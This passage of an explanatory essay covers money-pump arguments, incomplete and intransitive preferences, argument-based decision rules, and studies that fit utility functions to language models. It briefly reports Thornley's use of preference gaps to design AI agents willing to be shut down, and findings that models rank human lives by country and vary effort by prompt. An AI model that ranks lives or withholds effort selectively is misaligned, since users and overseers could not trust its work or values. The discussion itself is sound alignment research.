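The loss in the third assumption doesn't have to be money. It could be an afternoon of paperwork, so an agent whose most important goal is never to pay a broker could still satisfy the assumption.

The last assumption fails for some apparent cycles. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because refusing to climb would be cowardly. The argument about cowardice applies only when mountaineering is the alternative. Staying at home is then two different options, one cowardly and one not, so the three preferences don't form a cycle that anybody could exploit.

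The fourth assumption counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, not every avoidable loss. Gustafsson limits it this way because he accepts that in some infinite series of offers even an agent with flawless preferences must miss a sure gain. Rabinowicz doubts that even exploitation shows irrationality. He thinks a preference should also be judged by its grounds, and a cycle may have good grounds when the options differ in several respects. For example, the flat-hunter's cycle came from nine true arguments, and the broker hasn't refuted any of them.

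### A loss that gaps permit

The flat-hunter who insists on unanimity has no cycle in their preferences, but as the first section noted, they may still end up with d after starting with the slightly better a. They cannot compare either flat with b, so they may accept when a broker offers b for a and then d for b.

But they don't have to, because they can refuse either exchange without acting against a preference. The majority flat-hunter can't refuse the offers in the basic pump without doing so. The scheme is also unattractive for the broker, who may end up having only exchanged b for a.

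The loss is possible because a gap can survive a small change to one of the options. Philosophers use this feature to test for gaps, since a small improvement to one of two equally good options would normally settle the choice. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact rationality conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness, and concludes that they need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice.

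With foresight, the unanimous flat-hunter can refuse the first exchange, because it might lead to d, which is worse than a, and cannot lead to anything they prefer to a. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires them to refuse. Making both exchanges is irrational, so at least one of the exchanges must be irrational. The second can't be, because a is no longer available by then and d is not worse than b. So the first must be irrational, even if the flat-hunter never makes the second, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what they later happen to do.

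The same caution makes a different money pump work. The broker makes up to four offers and, as before, the dealings end if the flat-hunter accepts one. The table starts with the last offer because the flat-hunter reasons backwards from it.

| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing may lead to | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | b−1 | a | Either |
| Third | b | a or b−1 | Accept |
| Second | a−2 | b | Either |
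| First | a−1 | a−2 or b | Accept |

At the third offer, refusing could leave the agent with either b−1, which is worse than b, or a, which they don't prefer to b. At the first offer, refusing could leave them with a−2, and they don't prefer b to a−1. They therefore pay 1 euro to keep a, although they could have kept it for free by refusing all four offers.

This Precaution Money Pump relies on the argument for caution to force a loss on an agent with gaps. It also assumes that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it remains when the other is made slightly worse instead. A flat-hunter with no foresight would be safe from it. They would refuse the first two offers because a is better than a−1 and a−2, and the last two offers leave them free to choose. Petersen proves a general version of this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). If an agent has no chain of "at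 least as good as" judgements that returns to its start and includes a strict preference, then no series of offers with certain outcomes can force it into a loss when it considers only the options in front of it.

Whether gaps are irrational also affects the case for transitivity. Somebody who prefers one career to a second and the second to a third, but cannot compare the first with the third, violates transitivity without a cycle. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* therefore argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if incomplete preferences are permissible. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019), Doody argues that any plausible theory for agents with gaps will violate transitivity if it never lets them prefer one option to another that never does worse. He considers the resulting money pump more serious than the one aimed directly at gaps.

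### Indifference that is not transitive

The renter who ignores rent differences of less than 50 euros can suffer the same kind of permitted loss. They may exchange a flat at 900 euros for one at 930, and then that one for one at 960, although they prefer the first to the last. Luc can suffer it too under the BiPoss rule, which tied the lake with the forest and the forest with staying at home. He may give up the lake for the forest and then the forest for home, although he prefers the lake to home.

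The Precaution Money Pump can turn some of these permitted losses into forced ones. Gustafsson points out that indifference can take the place of a gap if it survives small losses. The pump then requires that a is better than a−2 and b is better than b−1, while a ties with b−1 and b ties with a−2. The four cities in the previous section have this pattern, so it can arise under Discri. It cannot arise for anybody whose indifference comes from a fixed threshold, so the renter is safe from this pump.

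A different construction does catch the renter. Suppose the rents of three flats depend on which of three subsidies the city adopts:

| Flat | First subsidy | Second subsidy | Third subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 900 | 960 | 930 |
| y | 960 | 930 | 900 |
| z | 930 | 900 | 960 |

Flat x is 60 euros cheaper than y under the first subsidy, and the other differences between them are too small for the renter to care about. By a dominance principle, the renter should prefer x to y, because x is at least as good under every subsidy and better under one. For the same reason they should prefer y to z and z to x, and this cycle is open to the Upfront Money Pump. (The renter also has to mind the broker's fee, so it can't be a single euro.)

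Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, calls this move, which Gustafsson first made in 2010, the most interesting attempt to extend the money pump beyond cycles. The move requires an assumption about uncertainty that the classic pump does not need and that some argument-based agents don't satisfy. The pessimist from the second section, who judges an option by its worst plausible outcome, rates all three flats equally if every subsidy is fully plausible, because each flat might cost 960 euros.

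### Sticking to a plan

Ned McClennen proposed in 1990 that agents should be *resolute*, choosing a plan at the start and then carrying it out. In the Upfront Money Pump, the majority flat-hunter could plan to keep a and refuse all three offers. To choose that plan, they need a way to choose from the whole set, because every flat loses to another in pairwise comparisons. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if nothing in the set is worth choosing, and benign otherwise. The flat-hunter's cycle is plausibly benign, since each flat comes first once, second once and third once, so all three seem equally worth choosing.

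The difficulty comes at the third offer, when the flat-hunter has to refuse c although they prefer it to a. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen answers that adopting a plan changes how the agent evaluates the later options. Gustafsson replies that an agent who escapes by changing its preferences has conceded that the original ones were defective. If the preferences haven't changed, the agent goes against the preference it has when it chooses, which he considers irrational. If the plan makes it impossible to accept the offer, the agent had an option to bind itself that the original problem didn't include.

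Rabinowicz rejects a related complaint, that a resolute agent has swapped the decision problem for an easier one. He says such an agent still faces a real decision at every step, unlike a robot. But he regards resoluteness as an ability that people have to different degrees, not as a requirement of rationality. Someone who can't bind their later self may choose rationally each time and still lose money.

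Gustafsson's objection that an agent would be choosing against its own preference is serious for agents with cyclic preferences, but it doesn't apply to a plan that only decides between options the agent hasn't ranked.

### Remembering what one turned down

Elliott Thornley uses this freedom in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He mainly disputes the claim that theorems show that agents who don't maximise expected utility will pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, establishes which preferences expected utility can represent, but not whether other preferences lead to losses. The claim about losses comes from money-pump arguments, which need substantive assumptions like those above.

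Thornley suggests that agents with gaps in their preferences never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. The unanimous flat-hunter may then exchange a for b but will not go on to accept d. In the Precaution Money Pump, if they have refused b, they will not accept b−1, and if they have refused a−1, they will not accept a−2. Refusing the first offer can now lead only to a or b, so they no longer have a reason to pay as a precaution.

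A simpler rule is to trade only for something strictly better. This stops the exchange from a to d, but it can make an agent miss a gain. Suppose the flat-hunter starts with d, and the broker will offer b for d and then a for b. Under this rule the flat-hunter refuses b, because they don't prefer it to d, so they never get a. John Wentworth once defended an agent of this kind as unexploitable. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, he withdrew the defence and accepted that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy.

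Petersen disputes that conclusion with a rule that looks forwards as well as back. The agent first finds the plans acceptable now, then excludes any that were worse than another plan available earlier. The second step only breaks ties, so the agent never chooses against a preference. Petersen proves that an agent with gaps who follows this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have reached. He extends the result to uncertain outcomes. For agents that use backward reasoning, it holds even when the chance of an event depends on what they plan to do afterwards. The theorems don't cover the renter or Luc, whose ties and strict preferences together form a circle.

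Gustafsson replied to Thornley in an online exchange that once the flat-hunter has b, the fact that they could have kept a gives them no reason to refuse d, because nothing still on offer is better than d. The rule therefore abandons separability, and he classes it as a form of resolute choice. Suppose two flat-hunters with the same preferences both have b and receive the same offer of d, but one inherited b and the other gave up a for it. Under the rule, the first may accept d and the second must refuse it. Gustafsson sees no rational difference between their situations.

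He also argues that avoiding money pumps can't be the reason for adopting the rule, since an agent could avoid them equally well by having complete preferences. That is true, but an agent that builds its preferences from arguments would then have to rank a against b even when its arguments don't settle which is better, whereas the rule requires only memory.

Another worry is that the rule completes the agent's preferences in practice. Thornley wants to use gaps to design artificial agents that are willing to be shut down, and the design fails if the gaps disappear. Petersen's example is a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule walks towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the water was just as acceptable at the start. Petersen proves that gaps remain even if the agent doesn't know which choices are coming. If no new options appear, the agent completes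 none of its preferences, and if new ones do appear, there is a limit to how many gaps it closes.

A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that the rule just makes the agent complete all its preferences at the start, when it picks its plan. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour. They differ on whether an agent still has a gap if it could have chosen otherwise at the start but no longer will.

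### When the loss itself becomes an argument

An agent that argues can treat "this would leave me worse off than I began" as one more argument, which the agents in these examples don't do.

The sentence might be a prediction that accepting this offer will lead the agent to accept the next two. That is just foresight, which stops the basic pump but not the Upfront Money Pump.

It might instead be a new consideration alongside rent, light and commute. Suppose the majority flat-hunter starts with a and counts this consideration against every option they originally ranked below a, namely b and any version of a with a fee. If it has the same weight as each of the other considerations, b and c tie two against two, and the pump no longer forces a loss. If it has double weight, c beats b by three to two. The flat-hunter then refuses to pay for a, refuses b, and accepts c, which they preferred to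 a from the start.

The pump stops, but only because the preferences have changed. The flat-hunter now ranks c above a, a above b, and c above b. This ranking has no cycle, so a utility function represents it. The extra argument produces a different coherent ranking for each starting point. Starting with b would have produced the ranking a, b, c, and starting with c would have produced b, c, a.

The protection also depends on memory. If the flat-hunter treats each flat as a fresh starting point, the broker can get them to pay for c today, b tomorrow and a the day after. They lose 3 euros, as in the basic pump, even though an argument against losses influenced every choice.

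Gustafsson also objects to preferences of this kind. He thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about having been pumped, because an agent that knows it will not keep *a* for free should treat the loss of *a* as already settled. This is less convincing here, because being no worse off at the end of a day's trading is an ordinary goal, and a person may have it for reasons unrelated to sunk costs. He also warns that if an outcome's description may include any fact about how the agent reached it, no sequence of choices will ever count as irrational. The same difficulty arose when the descriptions of cars included which other cars were for sale.

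For the flat-hunter with gaps, adding the consideration to the list has no effect. Under the unanimity rule, b and d remain incomparable because each is already better than the other on at least one of rent, light and commute, and a fourth consideration can't change that. The new consideration can help only as a tie-breaker, applied when the others don't settle the choice, which is how Thornley's rule works.

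### Exploitation by supplying arguments

An agent can also cycle through its options while its ranking is complete and transitive at every moment, if someone else controls which arguments it hears and when. Suppose a flat-hunter scores each flat by the strongest argument they know for it. The broker knows a stronger, true argument for every flat and reveals these arguments one at a time.

| What the broker reveals | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Exchange |
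|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 1 | 1 | None |
| c has a garden | 2 | 1 | 3 | a for c |
| b is next to the office | 2 | 4 | 3 | c for b |
| a's rent is fixed for ten years | 5 | 4 | 3 | b for a |

Each exchange costs 1 euro, and the argument that staying put saves a euro is too weak to matter. The flat-hunter ends up with a−3. A utility function represents their preferences in every row, and they never choose against it.

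If the broker can use only supporting arguments, the exchanges soon end, because each new argument has to be stronger than the last and the scale stops at 5. With counterarguments, they can continue as long as the broker can undermine the previous argument. For example, the broker might report that a planned tram line near flat a is delayed, then that the report concerned a different line, then that this correction was mistaken, and the flat-hunter may change flats each time.

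The broker may not even need new information. If only the consideration under discussion is active, c looks best when the topic is the commute, b when it is light, and a when it is rent. Somebody who starts with a and hears about the three topics in that order will switch to c, then b, then back to a, and the broker can repeat the conversation indefinitely.

Where the flat-hunter's arguments leave a gap, such influence doesn't obviously show a defect. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, point out that requiring preferences to stay the same however the options are described presupposes that rational preferences are complete.

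Rabinowicz describes a married couple in a similar position. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while the husband prefers z to y. They own everything jointly, but each can trade independently. The wife exchanges x for y, the husband exchanges y for z, and the wife exchanges z for x. If every exchange has a fee, the couple ends up back with x and less money, although neither has cyclic preferences. A flat-hunter whose attention shifts is like a series of such owners, each with a coherent ranking.

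Agents with precise probabilities are not immune either. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, an agent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will later become too sceptical about some claim and give it a probability of 1/2. It now thinks that the claim would still have a probability of 3/4 in that case. A bookmaker sells it two bets that it considers fair:

- A bet that it will become sceptical, which costs 1 and pays 5.
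- A bet on the claim itself, which costs 15 and pays 20, with a full refund if the agent doesn't become sceptical.

If the scepticism never comes, the agent loses the first bet and gets a refund on the second, so it is down by 1. If it does come, the agent gains 4 on the first bet, but then considers 10 a fair price for the second, sells it back, and loses 5, so it is again down by 1. Even an agent that foresees this will lose if the bookmaker will make the last offer regardless and adds a small reward to each bet. Rabinowicz denies that this makes the agent irrational, since it may have good reason to distrust its future beliefs.

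The case of the broker with true arguments differs from all of these because the flat-hunter can't know the whole scheme in advance. Knowing an argument before the broker makes it would already change the score. Rabinowicz and Gustafsson both require the victim of a money pump to have this knowledge, because losing to somebody who knows more isn't a sign of irrationality. By that standard, the loss in the table doesn't show that anything is wrong with the flat-hunter's preferences.

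They can still know that the broker earns a euro from every exchange and so has a motive to save the best argument for last. This undercuts the inference from "I have heard a strong argument for c" to "c is the best flat". The strongest-argument rule doesn't account for this, because an argument that nobody has mentioned adds nothing to a flat's score. An agent that maximises expected utility could allow for arguments the broker may be holding back, if it had probabilities for them. A simpler protection is to ask for every argument about all three flats before paying for anything, or to wait, as Franklin advised, until another day or two brings nothing new.

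## If a utility function fits the preferences, do the arguments still add anything?

If an agent's argument-built preferences are complete and transitive, they contain no cycle or gap for a broker to exploit. An ordinal utility function then represents them, and whether the arguments still add anything depends on the function's role. It may only summarise preferences that the agent formed in another way, as the tally in the first section does. Or it may be the source of the preferences, if the agent works out a value for each option and picks the option with the highest.

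Suppose Ana and Ben each judge a flat by its strongest argument, and both prefer flat a to flat b. Both like flat b for its low rent, an argument of strength 3. Ana prefers flat a because a new tram line will stop outside, and Ben prefers it because it has a garden. Each of these arguments has strength 4. A utility function that assigns 2 to flat a and 1 to flat b represents both people's preferences. Then the city cancels the tram line. Ana switches to flat b, and Ben still prefers flat a. Someone who knew their arguments could have predicted this difference, but someone who knew only the utility function could not, because it was the same for both of them.

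The dilemma relies on the claim that someone with the utility function could predict every choice without looking at the arguments, which is true only until an argument changes.

A defender of utility functions can reasonably reply that the function could assign numbers to outcomes, such as living next to a tram stop or having a garden, instead of assigning 2 and 1 to the flats. Because the cancellation lowers the probability that the line opens, it would then reduce the expected utility of flat a under Ana's function but not under Ben's. If their preferences come from functions of this kind, the functions predict their reactions to the news just as accurately as the arguments do. The arguments then add something only if they help determine or revise the utilities of outcomes.

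### What someone has to supply

Arguments can't derive values from facts alone. In the umbrella example, an agent with the same beliefs but the opposite priorities would leave the umbrella at home, and facts about clouds or rain don't show which priorities are right. Someone has to supply the priorities, and in Amgoud and Prade's framework these already amount to an ordinal utility function on outcomes. A critic can therefore fairly describe such arguments as utility theory in a different notation.

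Supporters of argument-based preferences can answer that their notation needs much less input. If an agent has n goals and each is either reached or missed, there are 2ⁿ possible outcomes, so twenty goals give more than a million. A utility function with no special structure needs a number for every outcome, while a list of priorities needs only one entry per goal.

In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (1989) describes how two fields avoid the longer list. Researchers who write planning programs treat an outcome as either satisfying all the goals or not, so they only have to list the goals. Decision theorists assume that only a few properties of the world matter.

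The shorter list can also represent fewer rankings. Suppose a tenant wants a garden, a balcony and a parking space, in that order of importance. These three goals give eight outcomes. Even if no two outcomes tie and reaching another goal always makes an outcome better, people with three goals could rank the outcomes in 48 ways. Adding up a fixed weight for each goal can produce only 12 of these rankings, and a lexicographic comparison only 6, one for each order of the goals.

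For this tenant, the lexicographic ranking places a garden alone above a balcony with a parking space, while fixed weights allow either order. But neither method allows the tenant to prefer a balcony to a parking space and also prefer a garden with parking to a garden with a balcony. These preferences are sensible because a balcony is less useful to somebody with a garden. Amgoud and Prade's values are coarser still. They depend only on the most important goal an outcome misses, so they divide the eight outcomes into four classes and rank all four outcomes without a garden equally.

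The list of priorities is therefore short because it assumes that the goals don't interact, not because it uses arguments. A utility function that makes the same assumption can be just as short, since a weighted sum needs only n weights. The remaining advantage of the priorities is that they only have to be in order, whereas the weights have to be numbers.

### Utilities that arguments can overturn

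Loui defends a proposal, from two other papers of the same year, that treats utilities as conclusions open to revision. Under this proposal, each analysis of a decision is an argument for an action. One analysis defeats another if it covers everything the other does, and more, and reaches a different result.

Loui's example is a traveller deciding whether to rent an Alfa or an economy car. The economy car has a utility of 2, and there is a 40% chance that the traveller's university department will pay for the Alfa.

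| What the analysis considers | Utility if the department pays | Utility if it doesn't | Expected utility of the Alfa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and driving the Alfa | 10 | −1 | 3.4 |
| Cost, driving the Alfa and the chairman's reaction | 8 | −4 | 0.8 |

The analysis that ignores the chairman is an argument for the Alfa. The fuller analysis defeats it and is an argument for the economy car. Further considerations, such as how colleagues will react, could change the result again. The traveller maximises expected utility in both analyses but assigns different utilities to the same two outcomes. The arguments determine which utilities to use.

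Loui also gives a way to keep the list of inputs short while allowing goals to interact. Each property of an outcome contributes a fixed amount, and the agent adds these up unless it knows of an exception. For example, smoking might contribute −20 and having cancer −50, but both together −60 instead of −70. The tenant with the garden could assign 10 to the garden, 6 to the balcony and 4 to parking, with an exception that a garden with a balcony is worth 12 instead of 16. A garden with parking is worth 14, so it now ranks above a garden with a balcony. In the worst case, every combination is an exception and the list is as long as before.

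This structure lets a critic contest one number at a time. Suppose one action is worth 3, a second is worth 1, and a third seems to be worth 5 because of one of its properties. The third action is preferred until somebody points out that it also has another property, and that the two together are worth only 2. The argument for the third action then fails, and the original argument for the first action applies again, unchanged.

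A follower of Savage would say that the first analysis of the Alfa was wrong. On Savage's view, as Loui describes it, considerations that are not explicit in a model are implicit in its numbers, so making them explicit cannot change the choice. The utility of 10 should already have reflected the chairman. Loui calls this a retreat to an ideal. To show the difficulty, he imagines phoning the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from San Francisco airport. Raiffa asks for all the relevant distinctions, and Loui has no time to list them. Raiffa then asks for the important ones, and Loui asks how important they have to be. Raiffa could build another model to calculate how much the omissions matter, but that model would raise the same question. Loui would prefer that Raiffa start with whatever comes to mind and refine the analysis later.

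Both sides can be right if the traveller would arrive at a fixed utility function given unlimited time. That function would then define the correct decision, and the arguments would be a practical way to approximate it. The arguments are more than an approximation if the order in which the traveller considers them changes the utilities, or if new considerations never stop changing the result. Loui questions whether "optimal" has a clear meaning when somebody can always extend the analysis.

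Loui admits that such agents are open to hypothetical Dutch books, sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. An agent might commit to one act, and further deliberation might then favour a second act that guarantees a loss when combined with the first. Loui replies that nobody would take the second act after committing to the first. This reply deals with bets held at the same time, but it doesn't help the flat-hunter in the previous section, whose broker reveals one argument after another, because each exchange there is reasonable given the flat they have at that moment.

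### Describing outcomes more finely

Another objection is that a utility function fits any behaviour if the outcomes are described in enough detail. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One explanation is that the person values an apple more than an orange. Another is a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases. This function fits perfectly but doesn't help predict what the person will buy tomorrow. Even an agent that does nothing maximises some function of this kind. Dietrich and List reached the same conclusion by labelling each option with its whole context.

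This weakens the first half of the dilemma. If a utility function exists whatever the agent does, even for someone who picks flats at random, then its existence is no objection to building preferences from arguments.

It also weakens the second half. The flat-hunter who pays 3 euros to get back to flat a could describe the result as "a, after dealing with the broker", which is a different outcome from having a. With enough such distinctions, no preferences form a cycle. The flat-hunter has still lost 3 euros, but to conclude that they are worse off by their own standards, the critic has to compare flat a with and without the 3 euros and ignore how the flat-hunter came to have the flat.

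A critic posing the dilemma therefore can't use a detailed description to show that arguments reduce to utility and then a coarse one to show that departing from utility is dangerous. Under a coarse description, preferences can form cycles that cost the agent money, but not every agent has a utility function. If there is no limit on detail, every agent has a utility function, but no agent is incoherent.

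The philosopher John Broome proposed a middle course in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His best-known example is the traveller from the previous section, who thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering. The traveller's preferences form a cycle unless avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one evening at home to another, in which case staying at home counts as two different outcomes.

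The majority flat-hunter gets the same rent, light and commute from flat a whether they turned down b or c. Unless they can give a reason to care which flat they turned down, Broome's rule treats the two outcomes as the same, and the cycle remains.

People who think that no preference is irrational in itself will reject Broome's rule, since it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. But if they also reject every other limit on how outcomes are described, they can't say that anyone's preferences are incoherent. Anyone who accepts the rule needs reasons to settle what the outcomes are before they can tell whether a utility function exists. The function can't replace those reasons, because it has nothing to assign numbers to until the outcomes are settled.

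### Reasons that a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly against treating preferences as basic. Much work on AI alignment assumes that a utility or reward function captures what people value. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking records only the result. Without the reasons, an AI system is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways that person would endorse.

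They consider treating a utility function as the source of preferences, with values such as helpfulness or beauty as its inputs. They see much to recommend this but think it falls short in three ways. It assumes that people can always weigh their values against one another. It doesn't record why someone makes a particular trade-off. And many values are too complex to be simple features of an option. For example, judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with existing work in the field.

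The point about complexity is the weakest of the three, because a utility function can take a novelty score as an input no matter how hard the score is to work out. The point about weighing values is stronger, but it applies only to people with gaps in their preferences. The point that utility functions don't explain trade-offs applies to all of them, including one that fits the preferences perfectly.

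Their alternative describes a decision in three stages:

- Evaluate: the person rates or ranks the options separately by each value.
- Commensurate: the person combines these ratings into one ranking as far as possible, in a way that may depend on the context.
- Decide: the person chooses an action using the resulting preferences, which may be incomplete.

Somebody might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They can evaluate both options for freedom and for security and still be unable to combine the results. When they buy groceries, they can usually weigh quality against cost easily. A utility function then fits their preferences about groceries, but they form those preferences by weighing first.

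People don't necessarily go through all three stages every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that habit can take their place, and that reasons may sometimes justify an action without having caused it. Arguments, like a utility function, can therefore summarize a choice without being its source, as when a person gives excellent arguments for a choice they made out of habit.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the criticism to institutions such as companies and markets. They point out that a person who puts career before relationships has the same preferences whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Similarly, a ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but it leaves out the claim that free speech helps people find the truth, which the two groups could usefully debate.

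Edelman and colleagues also say that preferences cannot easily represent that someone values honesty *because* it enables trust. This is true of a ranking, but less so of expected utility. An agent that values trust and believes that honesty leads to it will favour honesty, and will stop if it learns that the belief is false. Their other example, that family matters *as part of* a flourishing life, is harder to express in terms of expected utility because it isn't a claim about cause and effect. They concede that utility functions could encode such justifications, but only with impractically many possible states.

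They propose replacing it with "thick models of value", which record how values support one another and how they apply in new situations. AI companies now write down values for their models in plain text, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think that is enough either, because text alone has no structure for reliable reasoning. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They suggest Dung's theory of argumentation, among others, for the reasoning itself. A program could start from people's moral judgements, work out which sets of arguments are consistent with them, and use those sets to train a language model.

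Edelman and colleagues add that nobody can learn a person's values from choices alone. A researcher can't ask about infinitely many comparisons, so they have to select a few. They could test whether someone values integrity by asking them to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but they would have to understand integrity already to know to ask that.

### Utilities fitted to language models

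Researchers can test these ideas on language models, which can answer thousands of such questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They gave pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the two outcomes.

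They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as μ(x) rises further above μ(y).

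The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

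All this shows that a utility function summarises the answers well. Mazeika and colleagues also give two kinds of evidence that the answers come from one. They could predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it read the description. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Neither result is decisive, because information can be present in a model's internal activity without affecting its choices, and the open answers often departed from the fitted utilities.

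The method also can't detect gaps in a model's preferences, because a model that can't compare two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". When models had no clear preference, they often gave the same letter whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and count it as a 50–50 split, partly because this improves the fit. But a model that can't compare the outcomes might answer the same way.

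When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let GPT-4o give a neutral answer in *Randomness, Not Representation*, they could not reproduce the ranking of lives by country. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their stated preferences and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model.

These results show that forced choices can make preferences look more complete than they are, but they don't show that the models have no ranking. A model trained to decline to rank human lives would give neutral answers even if a ranking influenced its other behaviour. "Depends" may also mean only that the question leaves out something relevant.

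Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the fitted utilities affect anything besides the answers. They repeated the fitting with seven models, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise. The table shows how often, excluding ties, they preferred the work written under the first prompt in each pair.

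| Prompts compared | Preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could vary the quality of their work, but they didn't do better work to get the outcomes they ranked highly. This held even when the differences in utility were larger and, in the essay task, when the models could reason first. The fitted function therefore summarizes one kind of choice well but predicts effort poorly. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models because of the cost.

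Other experiments do find that models' preferences affect what they do. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to start work on whichever task they chose. Models chose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than the shorter version of creative ones. When they chose between questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some cycles came from a habit of picking the option in a particular position. Without the models with the strongest habit, the correlation was −0.60, and for choices between professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

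A utility function fitted in one setting may not fit another. To check this, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers in standard economic choice tasks with the preferences inferred from their behaviour in strategic games. The comparison has to allow for the fact that the choice tasks, unlike the games, are one-off decisions with no later rounds to anticipate.

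Models also have trouble providing a utility function for someone else. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay 50 euros for one item and 30 for another, 20 euros should compensate them for swapping the first for the second. The models' answers violated such requirements so much that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully.

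A model's stated reasons are not necessarily a better guide to its preferences than a fitted utility function. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They used the answers to estimate how heavily each model weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Many models were fairly consistent, but all of them had difficulty describing the weights that best explained their own decisions.

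A model's account of its reasons therefore needs testing as much as a fitted utility function does. One test is to defeat the stated reason and see whether the choice changes, as Ana's did when the city cancelled the tram line.
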